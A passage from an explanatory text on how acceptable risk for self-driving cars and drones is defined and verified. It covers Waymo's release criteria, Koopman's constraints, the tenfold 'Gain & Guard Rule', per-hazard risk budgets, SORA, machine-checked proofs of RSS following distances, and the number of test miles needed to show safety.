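Some of these criteria measure driving and others measure the company's work. Favarò and colleagues use several because no single method covers every source of risk with enough confidence. Crash rates, for example, show the total harm but may not reveal that the car handles one kind of junction badly. Scenario tests can reveal this, but only for situations somebody thought to include. The criterion on impeded progress covers the trouble Waymo's cars caused during the San Francisco blackout, much of which would not appear in a crash rate.

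The paper states that nobody can yet combine all these risks into one number. Waymo's staff compare each result with a target, and senior managers use their judgement to weigh the results together. They can also approve a release with restrictions, such as excluding dense fog, introducing it gradually or capping the fleet's mileage.

A mileage cap reduces some measures of risk but not others. Limiting the example fleet to 100 million miles a year would halve both the expected deaths, to 0.8, and the average resident's risk, which is the measure used in MEM. It would not change the death rate per mile, on which positive risk balance depends.

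Favarò and colleagues publish no targets, so an outsider can't use the criteria to judge a fleet. No criterion takes priority over the others. A single event has blocked a release, but a release decision seldom depends on one failing indicator alone. Good results on one criterion may therefore compensate for poor results on another.

The model driver in the collision tests is never impaired and always watches the conflict, which makes it better than most people. However, Koopman objects that such a model reacts only once a conflict is visible. A good driver would already have slowed down near a crowd, so a car could match the model and still approach the crowd too fast.

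### Harm that a lower total can hide

Koopman and Widen argue that positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that a fleet can reduce total deaths while moving risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers cause 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles among people in vehicles and 0.3 among pedestrians and cyclists, while the robotaxis cause 0.3 and 0.5. The total death rate falls by 20 percent, but the risk to pedestrians and cyclists rises by two thirds, and many of them will never use a robotaxi.

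Negligent driving is another reason not to judge acceptable risk by average deaths alone. Koopman and Widen imagine a case in which pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, but automated cars cause all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. If a person drove like that, few would excuse it by pointing to the national average.

Harm can also be concentrated in one kind of situation. Koopman imagines that automated cars reduce US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children hit on school crossings by speeding cars that ran red lights. He expects the public to reject this, and he is probably right.

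The example is weaker as an ethical argument. The deaths seem intolerable largely because the company could surely make its cars stop at red lights, so the natural comparison is with the same fleet after a repair, which would save even more people. If no repair were possible, banning the cars would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year, and it would be much harder to argue against them.

Koopman proposes to replace the single total with a set of constraints, all of which a fleet must meet. It must:

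- cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles
- avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver
- add no substantial risk for any identifiable group
- have no unresolved defects that would justify a recall
- obey the rules of the road unless it has a good reason not to
- never drive in a way that could cost a person their licence
- conform to the industry's safety standards
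- not make the transport system as a whole more dangerous.

The last constraint covers harm that a rate per mile leaves out. If cheap robotaxis cut deaths per mile by 20 percent but led people to travel 30 percent more miles by car, total deaths would rise by 4 percent.

The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used the word "satisficing" for ending a search once a solution meets every requirement. Unlike Waymo's managers, a regulator using Koopman's list could not let a low crash rate make up for frequent red-light violations.

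It is hard to decide what counts as a group or a pattern. If people are divided into enough groups, almost any fleet will be worse than human drivers for at least one of them. Chance will also produce alarms. If a regulator tests 20 independent groups and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Koopman's words "substantial" and "identifiable" help a little, but someone still has to turn them into thresholds.

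### Ten times safer, and never worse

In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets, a US organisation founded by people whose relatives were killed or seriously injured in traffic, proposed the "Gain & Guard Rule" in *Safety First, Always*. Under this rule, automated vehicles must reduce the rates of deaths, injuries and crashes at least tenfold compared with human driving before full commercial deployment, averaged over all the operating domains where they have permission to drive. They must also not increase these rates in any single domain.

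If wᵢ is the share of miles driven in domain i, Rᵢ the automated rate there and Hᵢ the human rate, one way to write the rule is

Σ wᵢRᵢ ≤ 0.1 · Σ wᵢHᵢ, and Rᵢ ≤ Hᵢ for every i.

The example fleet fails the first part by a wide margin, because it would need a rate of 0.1 and has 0.8.

The second part prevents a company from hiding bad results in one place behind good results elsewhere. By this formula, though, it matters only in domains that account for less than a tenth of the harm human drivers cause. A fleet that meets the tenfold requirement causes at most a tenth as much harm in total as human drivers do, so it cannot be worse than them in any other domain.

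Suppose a fleet that is much safer than people overall drives 1 percent of its miles in heavy rain at night, where it causes 5 deaths per 100 million miles and people cause 3. If it causes 0.04 deaths per 100 million miles elsewhere, its average is 0.09 and it passes the first part. It fails the second, but over 2 million rainy miles a year, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 for the fleet and 0.06 for people. Nobody could detect that difference from deaths for many decades.

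Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), whose author contributed to the framework and supports it, raises the same problem of scarce data. It suggests judging each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations, which are more common than deaths. It also proposes that regulators agree beforehand on a list of domains and a minimum amount of data for each. This is a sensible fix, provided that minor crashes and violations predict serious ones.

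The number ten is harder to justify. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which people considered a risk tolerable if it was four to five times lower than that of human driving, and broadly acceptable if it was a hundred times lower. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, the organisation's policy counsel calls tenfold a minimum that should eventually rise to a hundredfold.

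Changing Lanes argues that Waymo already meets the requirement, citing the company's figures of 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82 percent fewer with any injury. The first is about a seventeenfold reduction, but the second is less than sixfold. If the requirement applies to each rate separately, as its wording suggests, Waymo does not yet meet it for crashes with any injury.

### The cost of waiting

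The main objection to strict criteria is that they delay self-driving cars that would save lives. The company Five AI and the British car industry's trade body made this argument to the Law Commissions. According to Changing Lanes, RAND Corporation researchers modelled the choice in 2017 and found that deploying the cars when they are only somewhat better than human drivers saves more lives over thirty years than waiting for a 75 or 90 percent improvement.

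Human drivers in the US are involved in about 40,000 deaths a year. If automated cars drove 5 percent of the miles and caused 20 percent fewer deaths than the drivers they replaced, they would save about 400 lives a year. Delaying their deployment by five years would lead to about 2,000 more deaths.

This holds only if the cars are safer than whatever they replace. A robotaxi that takes home someone who would otherwise have driven drunk prevents more harm than the average trip does, while one that replaces a bus journey probably adds risk. The fleet in the example saves lives if it replaces average drivers on its roads, but not if it replaces sober, attentive drivers in new cars.

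Some advocates would accept more deaths now to develop autonomous vehicles sooner. Koopman and Widen object that this puts present road users at risk for the benefit of future ones. They also point to the death in a 2018 test, which happened much sooner than expected from the death rate of human drivers.

The objection about delay is weak against a rule that applies to each domain separately, because an operator whose cars are dangerous in heavy rain at night can keep them off the road at those times and run them in other conditions. Risk to a particular group, such as pedestrians, is harder to avoid because pedestrians are nearly everywhere, but the operator can often reduce it by having the cars drive more slowly.

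The objection is much stronger against the tenfold average. Families for Safe Streets would allow supervised pilots at lower levels, such as twofold or fourfold improvements, which reduces the harm from delay but does not remove it. If human drivers cause 1.0 death per 100 million miles, a fleet that is twice as safe saves one life a year by driving 200 million miles a year. If the fleet is restricted to a pilot of 20 million miles a year, it saves one life every ten years.

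The large margin makes the verdict depend less on the choice of baseline. A fleet ten times safer than the average American driver would cause 0.135 deaths per 100 million miles, a lower rate than every human baseline in the table. Koopman and Widen note that such a margin could let analysts ignore minor differences between drivers, cars and roads, but that it may also be much stricter than a real reduction in harm requires. A regulator with good data on comparable human drivers could therefore accept a smaller margin.

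## Turning an accepted level of risk into numerical limits

A target such as 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles applies to a whole fleet over a long period, but a car has to choose a speed for passing the next parked van. To connect the two, engineers first express the accepted total as a rate, such as serious injuries per hour of driving. They then give each hazard a share of that rate, often called its risk budget, and work out which speed, distance or failure probability keeps the hazard within its share.

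### Dividing the total among hazards

The total risk is a sum over all the scenarios that the system may meet:

R = Σ Eᵢ · Pᵢ · Sᵢ.

Eᵢ is the exposure, the number of times per hour that scenario i occurs. Pᵢ is the probability that it ends in a collision, and Sᵢ is the probability that the collision seriously injures someone. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, take the exposure from recordings of ordinary traffic and the other two factors from simulations. If a hazard has a share Bᵢ of the total, the limit for each encounter is

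Pᵢ · Sᵢ ≤ Bᵢ / Eᵢ.

BMW used this kind of calculation for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains the method with simplified figures, which lead to different decisions for different hazards. A tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead about 6 times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacts and one such collision in ten causes a severe injury, the rate of severe injuries is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which the engineers accept without a safety measure. Automatic lane changes would need a failure rate that looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so the engineers leave that function out.

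The remaining hazard is a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane, which the car meets once in 50 hours. If the car never reacted and one collision in ten was fatal, there would be 2 × 10⁻³ deaths per hour. The engineers allow 10⁻⁹, so the car may hit the vehicle in at most one encounter in 2 million.

Leaving out a function or a road condition can also lower the total accepted risk. If that total comes from a comparison with human drivers, and people have fewer accidents in the conditions that remain, the system must beat a lower accident rate.

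Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, divide the total accepted risk by type of incident instead of by hazard. They set a maximum frequency for each level of severity, from near misses to deaths. In one of their invented examples, 70 percent of collisions with pedestrians or cyclists at under 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30 percent cause moderate ones. If a developer allows one such collision in 100,000 hours, these collisions use up 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour of the limit for light injuries and 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour of the limit for moderate ones.

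Warg and colleagues expect some people to object to stating in a document how many people a car may injure. They reply that existing standards also set such limits, but less openly, through their integrity levels.

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

In this example with invented figures, a developer accepts a total of 10⁻⁵ serious injuries per hour of driving and allots a tenth of that, 10⁻⁶, to injuries to pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. For a fleet that drives 10 million hours a year, this share permits 10 serious injuries a year.

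The car passes 20 of these blind spots an hour, and once in 100,000 passes a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead. That makes 2 × 10⁻⁴ events per hour, so the chance of a serious injury in each event may be at most 10⁻⁶ / (2 × 10⁻⁴), or 0.5 percent.

If the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², it stops within 10 m as long as

0.5v + v²/14 ≤ 10,

which holds up to about 8.8 m/s (32 km/h). Above that speed, the outcome gets worse quickly. From 10 m/s the car hits the pedestrian at 5.5 m/s, and from 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) at 12.3 m/s.

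The share allows some collisions. Suppose the chance of serious injury is 0.5 percent at an impact speed of 2 m/s and grows with the square of that speed. The car may then drive at 9.0 m/s, because it would slow to 2 m/s by the time it hit the pedestrian.

The table shows how the limit changes if the developer has misjudged the exposure by a factor of ten. In the last column, one in ten pedestrians steps out only 5 m ahead.

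| Pedestrian steps out | Allowed chance of serious injury | Speed limit if all step out at 10 m | Speed limit if one in ten steps out at 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000,000 passes | 5% | 10.4 m/s | 10.1 m/s |
| Once in 100,000 passes | 0.5% | 9.0 m/s | 7.6 m/s |
| Once in 10,000 passes | 0.05% | 8.9 m/s | 5.8 m/s |

When everyone steps out at 10 m, a tenfold underestimate requires only a small correction, from 9.0 to 8.9 m/s, because the car stops almost in time at the lower speed. But if the developer doesn't notice the error and keeps the limit at 9.0 m/s, the car will injure ten times as many people as the share permits. The error matters much more in the last column, because the car can stop in time for the nearest pedestrians only at 5.6 m/s or less, so any higher limit depends on how rare those pedestrians are.

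The same share can set a limit on missed detections. A car that hits a pedestrian at 8.8 m/s without braking has about a 10 percent chance of causing a serious injury. If all pedestrians step out at a distance of 10 m, the car can miss at most one in 20 of them, or one in 200 if pedestrians step out ten times as often. If a developer uses the whole share on missed detections, none of it remains to allow a higher speed.

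In *Automated Driving Safety*, Böddeker, von Wendorff and colleagues similarly derive limits for hidden pedestrians from accident statistics. They observe that even safe drivers do not drive as safely as they could, because they weigh the risk of a hidden pedestrian against the speed of traffic. For an automated car, someone has to make that decision in advance. RSS does this by assuming a maximum speed for pedestrians and disregarding anyone faster. A risk calculation can also include faster pedestrians, weighted by how often they appear.

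### Precautionary safety

A single limit of 7.6 m/s past every parked van would be needlessly slow on an industrial estate at 3 a.m. and perhaps too fast outside a school at 3 p.m. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos et al., 2026) proposes that the car adapt its limits as it drives. The calculation uses the car's capabilities (such as its braking), external conditions, statistics on what other road users do, and estimates of how well they and the car can avoid a collision once something goes wrong.

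*A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, a poster by the same researchers, sets out the steps. The car estimates how likely each dangerous event is in the current scene and how likely that event is to cause harm, given the car's speed and how it would brake. It then compares the results with the permitted frequencies. If the results are too high, the car changes its speed or its planned emergency response and recalculates until they are within the limits.

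The case study involves a jaywalking pedestrian and a car following close behind the automated car. Harder braking protects the pedestrian but makes a rear-end collision more likely. The following car therefore limits how hard the automated car should brake, which lowers the speed at which it may drive. In the example with the parked van, the automated car can stop within 10 m from a speed of up to 8.8 m/s. If the following car limits braking to 4 m/s², that maximum speed falls to 7.2 m/s.

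Gyllenhammar and colleagues found in simulation that using separate limits for several levels of injury was safer. This makes sense, because a single limit on collisions would count a dented bumper the same as a badly hurt pedestrian. But a simulation with two kinds of accident only demonstrates the method. It doesn't show whether a car in real traffic could estimate the probability of each level of injury well enough.

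The statistics are the hardest part to obtain. *Efficient Strategies for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, 2025) allows for uncertainty in the probabilities, so that with little data the car takes only decisions known to meet the limits. A simple way to do this is to use the highest rate consistent with the data. If cars have passed 10,000 vans and no pedestrian has stepped out, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. With that rate and the distances in the last column of the table, the limit is 5.6 m/s. It can rise as the fleet collects more data.

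The statistics also have to match the place where the car drives. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and Törngren, 2026) relies on the operational design domain (ODD) to keep the car in conditions where its models are valid.

### Chance constraints

A car also has to allow for errors in what it perceives. A chance constraint requires the probability of a violation to stay below a threshold ε, for example

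P(true gap < safe gap) ≤ ε.

*Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne, 2019) proposes carrying uncertainty from perception through the prediction of other drivers' intentions to the planner, which keeps the collision risk below a given threshold. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to safety envelopes by enlarging the RSS distances until the probability that the true envelope is larger than the one in use falls below the threshold.

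*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes another extension of RSS, in which the perception system's confidence gives a lower bound on the probability that an action is safe. The review adds that a valid risk calculation would still need real-world figures for how often each scene occurs.

Later work separates perception errors that affect safety from those that do not. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) starts from a detected failure, constructs another plausible version of the scene, and compares the risk of the planned movement in both versions. A car that mistakes a roadside bin for a bush can carry on, but a small error in the position of a cyclist ahead may require a safety manoeuvre.

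A value of ε that looks cautious may permit a lot of harm. Suppose a car judges 200 gaps an hour, and one violation in 100 leads to a serious injury. If ε allows a violation in 1 percent of those judgments, the car would seriously injure someone every 50 hours on average. To stay within 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per hour, ε can be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. Choosing ε is therefore a policy decision about how many people may be hurt, even if it appears only as a constant in the planner's code.

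If errors in the measured gap follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, reducing ε from 1 percent to 5 × 10⁻⁷ only increases the margin the car needs from 1.2 m to 2.4 m. But the 2.4 m figure is only correct if the normal distribution holds even for errors so rare that the developer may never have recorded one. If the sensor occasionally misses a car altogether, a 2.4 m margin would not keep the risk to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

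### SORA, a regulator's version for drones

Drone regulators follow a similar chain, mostly using tables. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) covers flights that are too risky for the simple rules for low-risk drones but don't need full aircraft certification. Aviation authorities and drone companies from many countries worked on version 2.5, which appeared as JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, adopted it in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

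In total, drones should cause fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The limit for collisions with crewed aircraft is one per 10 million flight hours in mainly uncontrolled airspace and one per billion in mainly controlled airspace. These limits are meant to keep drones from endangering bystanders more than crewed aviation does.

The operator first finds the ground risk class, from 1 to 10, using the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below. A drone 2.5 m across with a top speed of 30 m/s is in class 6 over a suburb with just under 5,000 people per square kilometre. Each tenfold increase in population density adds one class. Precautions that cut the risk by about 90 percent subtract one. If buildings shelter most people and the drone has a suitable parachute, its class can fall from 6 to 4.

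The air risk class, from a to d, depends on how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft. Each of the two classes requires a minimum assurance level, from I to VI, and the operation needs the higher of the two:

| Minimum assurance level | Required by ground risk class | Required by air risk class |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 or 2 | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | none |
| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | none |
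| VI | 7 | d |

In air risk class b, the example drone needs level III with the two precautions and level V without them. Level V is more expensive to meet because it requires a type certificate from EASA, while at level III the authority may accept the designer's own statement that the design meets the requirements.

According to Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, regulators assume that a level II operation loses control less than once in 100 flight hours, and each further level reduces the rate tenfold. At level III the rate is once in 1,000 hours, so to meet the total, at most one loss of control in 1,000 may kill someone on the ground. But EASA states that the level is not quantitative. In practice it determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives on matters such as design, maintenance and training. The assumption that meeting those objectives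 limits loss of control to once in 1,000 hours depends largely on expert judgement.

SORA also specifies the shape of the envelope. The drone normally stays inside the flight geography. If it enters the surrounding contingency volume, the crew must bring it back or land it safely. If it leaves the contingency volume too, SORA counts this as a loss of control, and the crew starts emergency procedures, which may end the flight. The drone should then come down inside the ground risk buffer, a strip of land around the contingency volume. Under the simplest rule, the strip's width equals the drone's flying height.

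The population figure has the same role as the number of pedestrians behind vans, and it can be just as wrong. EASA notes that maps based on census data may show shops and parks as unpopulated even when they are full of people during the day. If the true density is ten times the mapped density, the example drone belongs in class 5 and needs level IV.

EASA's main safeguard is to make operators base their assessment on the most densely populated part of the area, even if the drone crosses it in a minute. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, by the consultancy Egis, objects that the method can still inflate the required level artificially and make approval difficult. This is a real drawback for flights mostly over farmland. But if operators could use the average density, a long flight over fields could offset the risk of briefly crossing a crowd.

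### What the arithmetic hides

Multiplying probabilities is safe only if the failures are independent. In BMW's example, the car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect the obstacle. If the sensors fail independently, each can miss the obstacle about once in 2,400 encounters and the system will still meet the limit of one failure in 2 million. But if spray from a lorry blinds two of them at once in one encounter in 100,000, the system fails at least 20 times as often as the limit allows, however good each sensor is otherwise. Clear glass, like that of the bus shelters in Chicago, can also make cameras and lidar fail together.

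Averages can hide shared causes too. Suppose it rains a tenth of the time, and in rain people step into the road five times as often and are five times as likely to be injured when they do. An analyst who multiplies the two yearly averages will underestimate the injury rate by about 40 percent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends either using cautious estimates or splitting the scenario, in this example into wet and dry roads. EASA similarly advises operators who fly several drones at once to look for failures that could affect them all.

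The sum also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of. BMW's engineers know of no method that is guaranteed to find every hazard. Warg and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by defining incident types that cover every possible collision, whatever its cause. The collision in Miami in which a train destroyed a delivery robot would fit one of these types even if nobody had considered railway crossings. However, the developer still has to show that each type of collision is rare enough, and can estimate its frequency only from known causes or past accidents. *Safe AI* (2022) concludes that very little is known about how to construct safety envelopes systematically, and that they need continual adapting.

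A risk budget, like a lower death toll, can fall more heavily on some people than on others. Warg and colleagues warn against meeting a low limit on deaths with a design whose victims are all children, but a limit on the total does not rule out such a design.

The same thing can happen gradually during development. BMW's method lets engineers move shares between hazards when a part of the system performs better or worse than expected. Suppose rear-end collisions and collisions with pedestrians behind vans each have a share of 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per hour, and rear-end collisions turn out to cause only half that many. If the engineers move the unused half to the pedestrian hazard so that the car can drive faster, the total stays the same but the permitted risk to pedestrians rises by 50 percent. A separate limit for each group of people would prevent this but give engineers less flexibility.

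A rate per hour also doesn't limit the risk to any one person. Suppose a delivery company flies drones for 50,000 hours a year over the same 1,000 residents, with about six in the air at any time. At one death per million flight hours, the company meets SORA's total. But the average resident's risk of being killed is 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, five times the limit under minimum endogenous mortality.

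## Proving and testing the limits before deployment

In the example with the parked vans, a limit of 9 m/s keeps injuries within their share of the accepted risk only if four conditions hold. The calculation behind the limit must be right, and the car's software must apply the limit. The car must detect the vans and the pedestrians. Pedestrians must step out no more often, and no closer to the car, than the developer assumed. Each condition needs a different kind of evidence.

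| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the limit right? | Proof or calculation for a model of the motion | From 8.8 m/s, the car stops within 10 m |
| Does the code implement it? | Proofs about the code and tests of it | The software never exceeds 9 m/s beside a van |
| Does the car perceive well enough to apply it? | Tests on sensor data with known contents | The detector misses at most one pedestrian in 200 |
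| Do the assumptions hold in the world? | Measurements in real traffic | One pedestrian steps out in 100,000 passes |

Strong evidence in one row can't make up for a gap in another. For example, a proof of the speed limit doesn't make a car safe if the car fails to detect the van.

### A machine-checked proof of RSS

*Slow Down, Move Over* describes a proof of the RSS following distance in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems in which software decisions control continuous motion. The model has two cars in one lane. In each cycle, the cars can have any accelerations that the RSS rules permit, and they move according to the equations of motion. The cycle can repeat any number of times.

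The researchers proved that no sequence of permitted choices leads to a collision. To do this, they had to find a condition that every cycle preserves:

x_r + v_r²/2b_r ≤ x_f + v_f²/2b_f,

where x is position, v is speed, b is braking deceleration, and r and f stand for the rear and front cars. The left side is the point where the rear car would stop if it braked as gently as the rules allow. The right side is the point where the front car would stop if it braked as hard as it could.

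They also proved that the RSS distance is no longer than necessary. If the cars start any closer, the worst permitted behaviour ends in a crash. Both results also hold for cars driving towards each other. The researchers left the sideways rules for later because a car can reverse its sideways drift without stopping first, so the same argument doesn't directly apply. Their model also ignores tyre friction, which would make the equations much harder to handle.

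### From the model to the code

The proof covers every controller that obeys the rules, but a real car needs one that picks a specific acceleration each time. The researchers wrote a simple controller that does this and proved that it always chooses an acceleration the model permits, so the safety proof covers it too. They then translated programs of this kind into Python, using translation rules they had also proved correct. The proof of the translation rules assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers.

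If the Python program produces a collision in simulation, the same collision is possible in the model. Simulated collisions therefore help engineers correct a model they have not yet proved safe.

For code without a proof, KeYmaera X can derive a monitor from the model. The monitor compares the situation before and after each control step and raises an alarm if the model does not permit the change. In one test, a rear car with a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised the alarm at that moment, when braking would still have prevented the crash that followed. The testers found this fault easily because they had chosen the worst case, and they expect subtler faults to require an extensive search.

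Proof works best on small components of this kind. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on automated laboratories, adds that failed proofs are also useful because they produce counterexamples that ordinary tests might miss.

### Proofs with the help of language models

Such proofs used to need an expert for each new system. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent et al., 2026) uses GPT-5 to write them instead. GPT-5 proposes a series of proof steps, KeYmaera X checks them, and GPT-5 summarises what went wrong before trying again. A mistake by GPT-5 wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because KeYmaera X rejects any step that does not follow.

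The five test problems included a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction that must not overheat, and the cooling of a nuclear power plant. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none of them. GPT-5 solved two when it received the full list of its past attempts, and all five when it worked from its summaries instead, with at most eight runs and $24 of computing per problem. The cooling problem had taken a human expert three days.

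The same method can also construct an envelope. For four of the five problems, it produced a set of permitted control choices and a proof that a controller limited to them never fails or gets stuck. The results contain symbols instead of numbers, so an envelope for a train can hold for any weight. The method makes proofs much less work, but people still have to supply the equations of motion and decide what counts as failure. If they leave out tyre friction, the language model's proof will apply only to a car without it.

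### A pedestrian the car does not detect

In the RSS model, x_f is the true position of whatever is in front, but the car has only a measurement of it. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead and the detector misses them, the software calculates the gap to the next object it has detected, perhaps a lorry 80 m away. That gap is safe, so the car may accelerate, even though the code does exactly what the proof requires. A monitor derived from the model also raises no alarm if it relies on the same measurements.

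A margin for sensor error doesn't help when a detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no measurement to apply it to. To prove that a detector never misses a pedestrian, engineers would need a mathematical description of every image that contains one, and nobody has such a description.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, chose an easier task. They studied small neural networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. At each of many points along a route, they took one image in clear weather and another from the same spot in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined all the blends between the two:

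image(s) = clear + s · (disturbed − clear), with s between 0 and 1.

A program traced this range of images through the network's layers to calculate an interval that must contain every steering command the network could give. The car had 0.67 m to spare on each side of the lane. At 20 mph, a steering error of 0.84° would carry the car across that margin in 1.85 seconds, so the researchers limited the average error along the route to 0.84°.

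On a simulated highway, the calculations agreed with the test drives. On a city road with tighter corners, a network trained only on clear images had an average error of 69 percent of the limit in full-strength fog and 37 percent in full-strength low sun, so it would have passed a check at full strength in both conditions. But the error was largest at intermediate strengths, where it reached 101 percent of the limit in fog and 187 percent in low sun.

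Ghalan and colleagues point out that this network left its lane on every lap in both conditions. But those laps used full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit, so the results at intermediate strengths don't really explain the failures. More likely, average steering error is an imperfect measure of whether a car stays in its lane. The researchers have not yet run laps at the intermediate strengths.

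The proofs also cover only blends of these images. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones, so an equal blend of a clear image and a foggy one doesn't quite show thinner fog. The team had to leave out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that describing the disturbance is the hard part, since the calculation takes only minutes.

### Zero failures in 3/p trials

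For most perception systems, then, the evidence has to come from tests. Suppose a detector misses each pedestrian with probability p. The chance that it misses none of n pedestrians is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence chooses n so that this chance is only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the detector completes n trials without a miss, either its miss rate is below p or it got a result that a detector with a miss rate of p or higher would get at most one time in 20.

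In the example with the vans, the strictest requirement was that the car miss at most one pedestrian in 200. Showing this takes 598 pedestrians without a miss, which is a manageable test. However, each must be a separate trial, so successive images of one person don't count separately. The pedestrians must also resemble those the car will meet. *CUBICS* (2026) stresses that the failure rates of perception components depend on the conditions, so a single overall rate is not enough.

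Suppose the detector misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians by day and 5 percent at night, and a tenth of all pedestrians appear at night. Its overall miss rate is 0.59 percent, so it should fail. It has only a 3 percent chance of passing if the sample is representative, but a 55 percent chance if the testers work only by day.

Demonstrating much lower failure rates takes more data, unless the car has several independent ways to detect the same object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that 100,000 hours of recordings could then support a target of one fatal sensing error in a billion hours. Their arithmetic is roughly right. Two independent systems that each fail once in about 32,000 hours will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and testing each system takes 3/p, or about 95,000 hours of data. But the two may share causes of failure, such as clear glass. If they share even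 one failure in 1,000, they will fail together about once in 32 million hours.

### Road deaths and test miles

Car developers long hoped to demonstrate safety by driving test cars for enough miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive. Human drivers in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

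The human figure has barely changed. It was 1.10 in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), which gives about 272 million miles. The distance depends far more on what the developer wants to show:

| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a single event |
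|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths than human drivers | 1.09 | 275 million |
| A tenth as many deaths | 0.109 | 2.75 billion |
| Fewer reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Fewer reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

Even a car that causes half as many deaths per mile as human drivers would probably fail such a test, because it has only a 22 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a fatality rate like the human one would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate that rate to within 20 percent.

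*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which RAND derived from the exact formula above. RAND used the normal distribution only where it expected more than 30 failures.

If a death occurs during the test, extending the test until the results look good makes an unsafe car more likely to pass. A test that allows one death from the outset needs 4.7/p miles, or 435 million. If a developer instead plans for zero deaths and extends the test to 435 million miles after the first, the car gets two chances to pass. For a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers, this raises the chance of passing from 5 to 7.6 percent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* therefore rules out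 such extensions unless the developer uses a statistical method designed for them.

The effect of a single failure on confidence can also depend on the assessor's prior beliefs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) analyzes this effect for software that detects unsafe driving. Under some prior beliefs, a run of further successes restores the lost confidence, but under another, a single failure permanently reduces confidence to zero.

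Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a short lemma to argue against relying on test miles. If an accident has probability p per hour and a car drives for 1/p hours, the chance of no accident is (1 − p)^(1/p). Since 1 − p is at least e^(−2p) for small p, this chance is at least e^(−2), or 13.5 percent, and its actual value is close to 37 percent. A flawed car will therefore often complete a test of that length without an accident, as a perfect car would.

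The paper's target of one fatal accident in a billion hours equals an average of one every 30 billion miles at 30 mph. By the paper's lemma, a test drive of that length is still too short to show that a vehicle meets the target. Showing it with 95 percent confidence would take about 90 billion miles without a fatal accident.

### Starting again after a change

Worse, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, the count goes back to zero if the developer changes one line of the planning software, because the change may introduce a new fault. Developers update their software constantly, so no version would finish the test.

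Taken literally, this is too strict, because correcting a spelling mistake on the passenger's screen does not invalidate the evidence from 30 billion miles. But after a substantive change, it is hard to say how much the old evidence still counts, and developers often either keep all of it or discard it.

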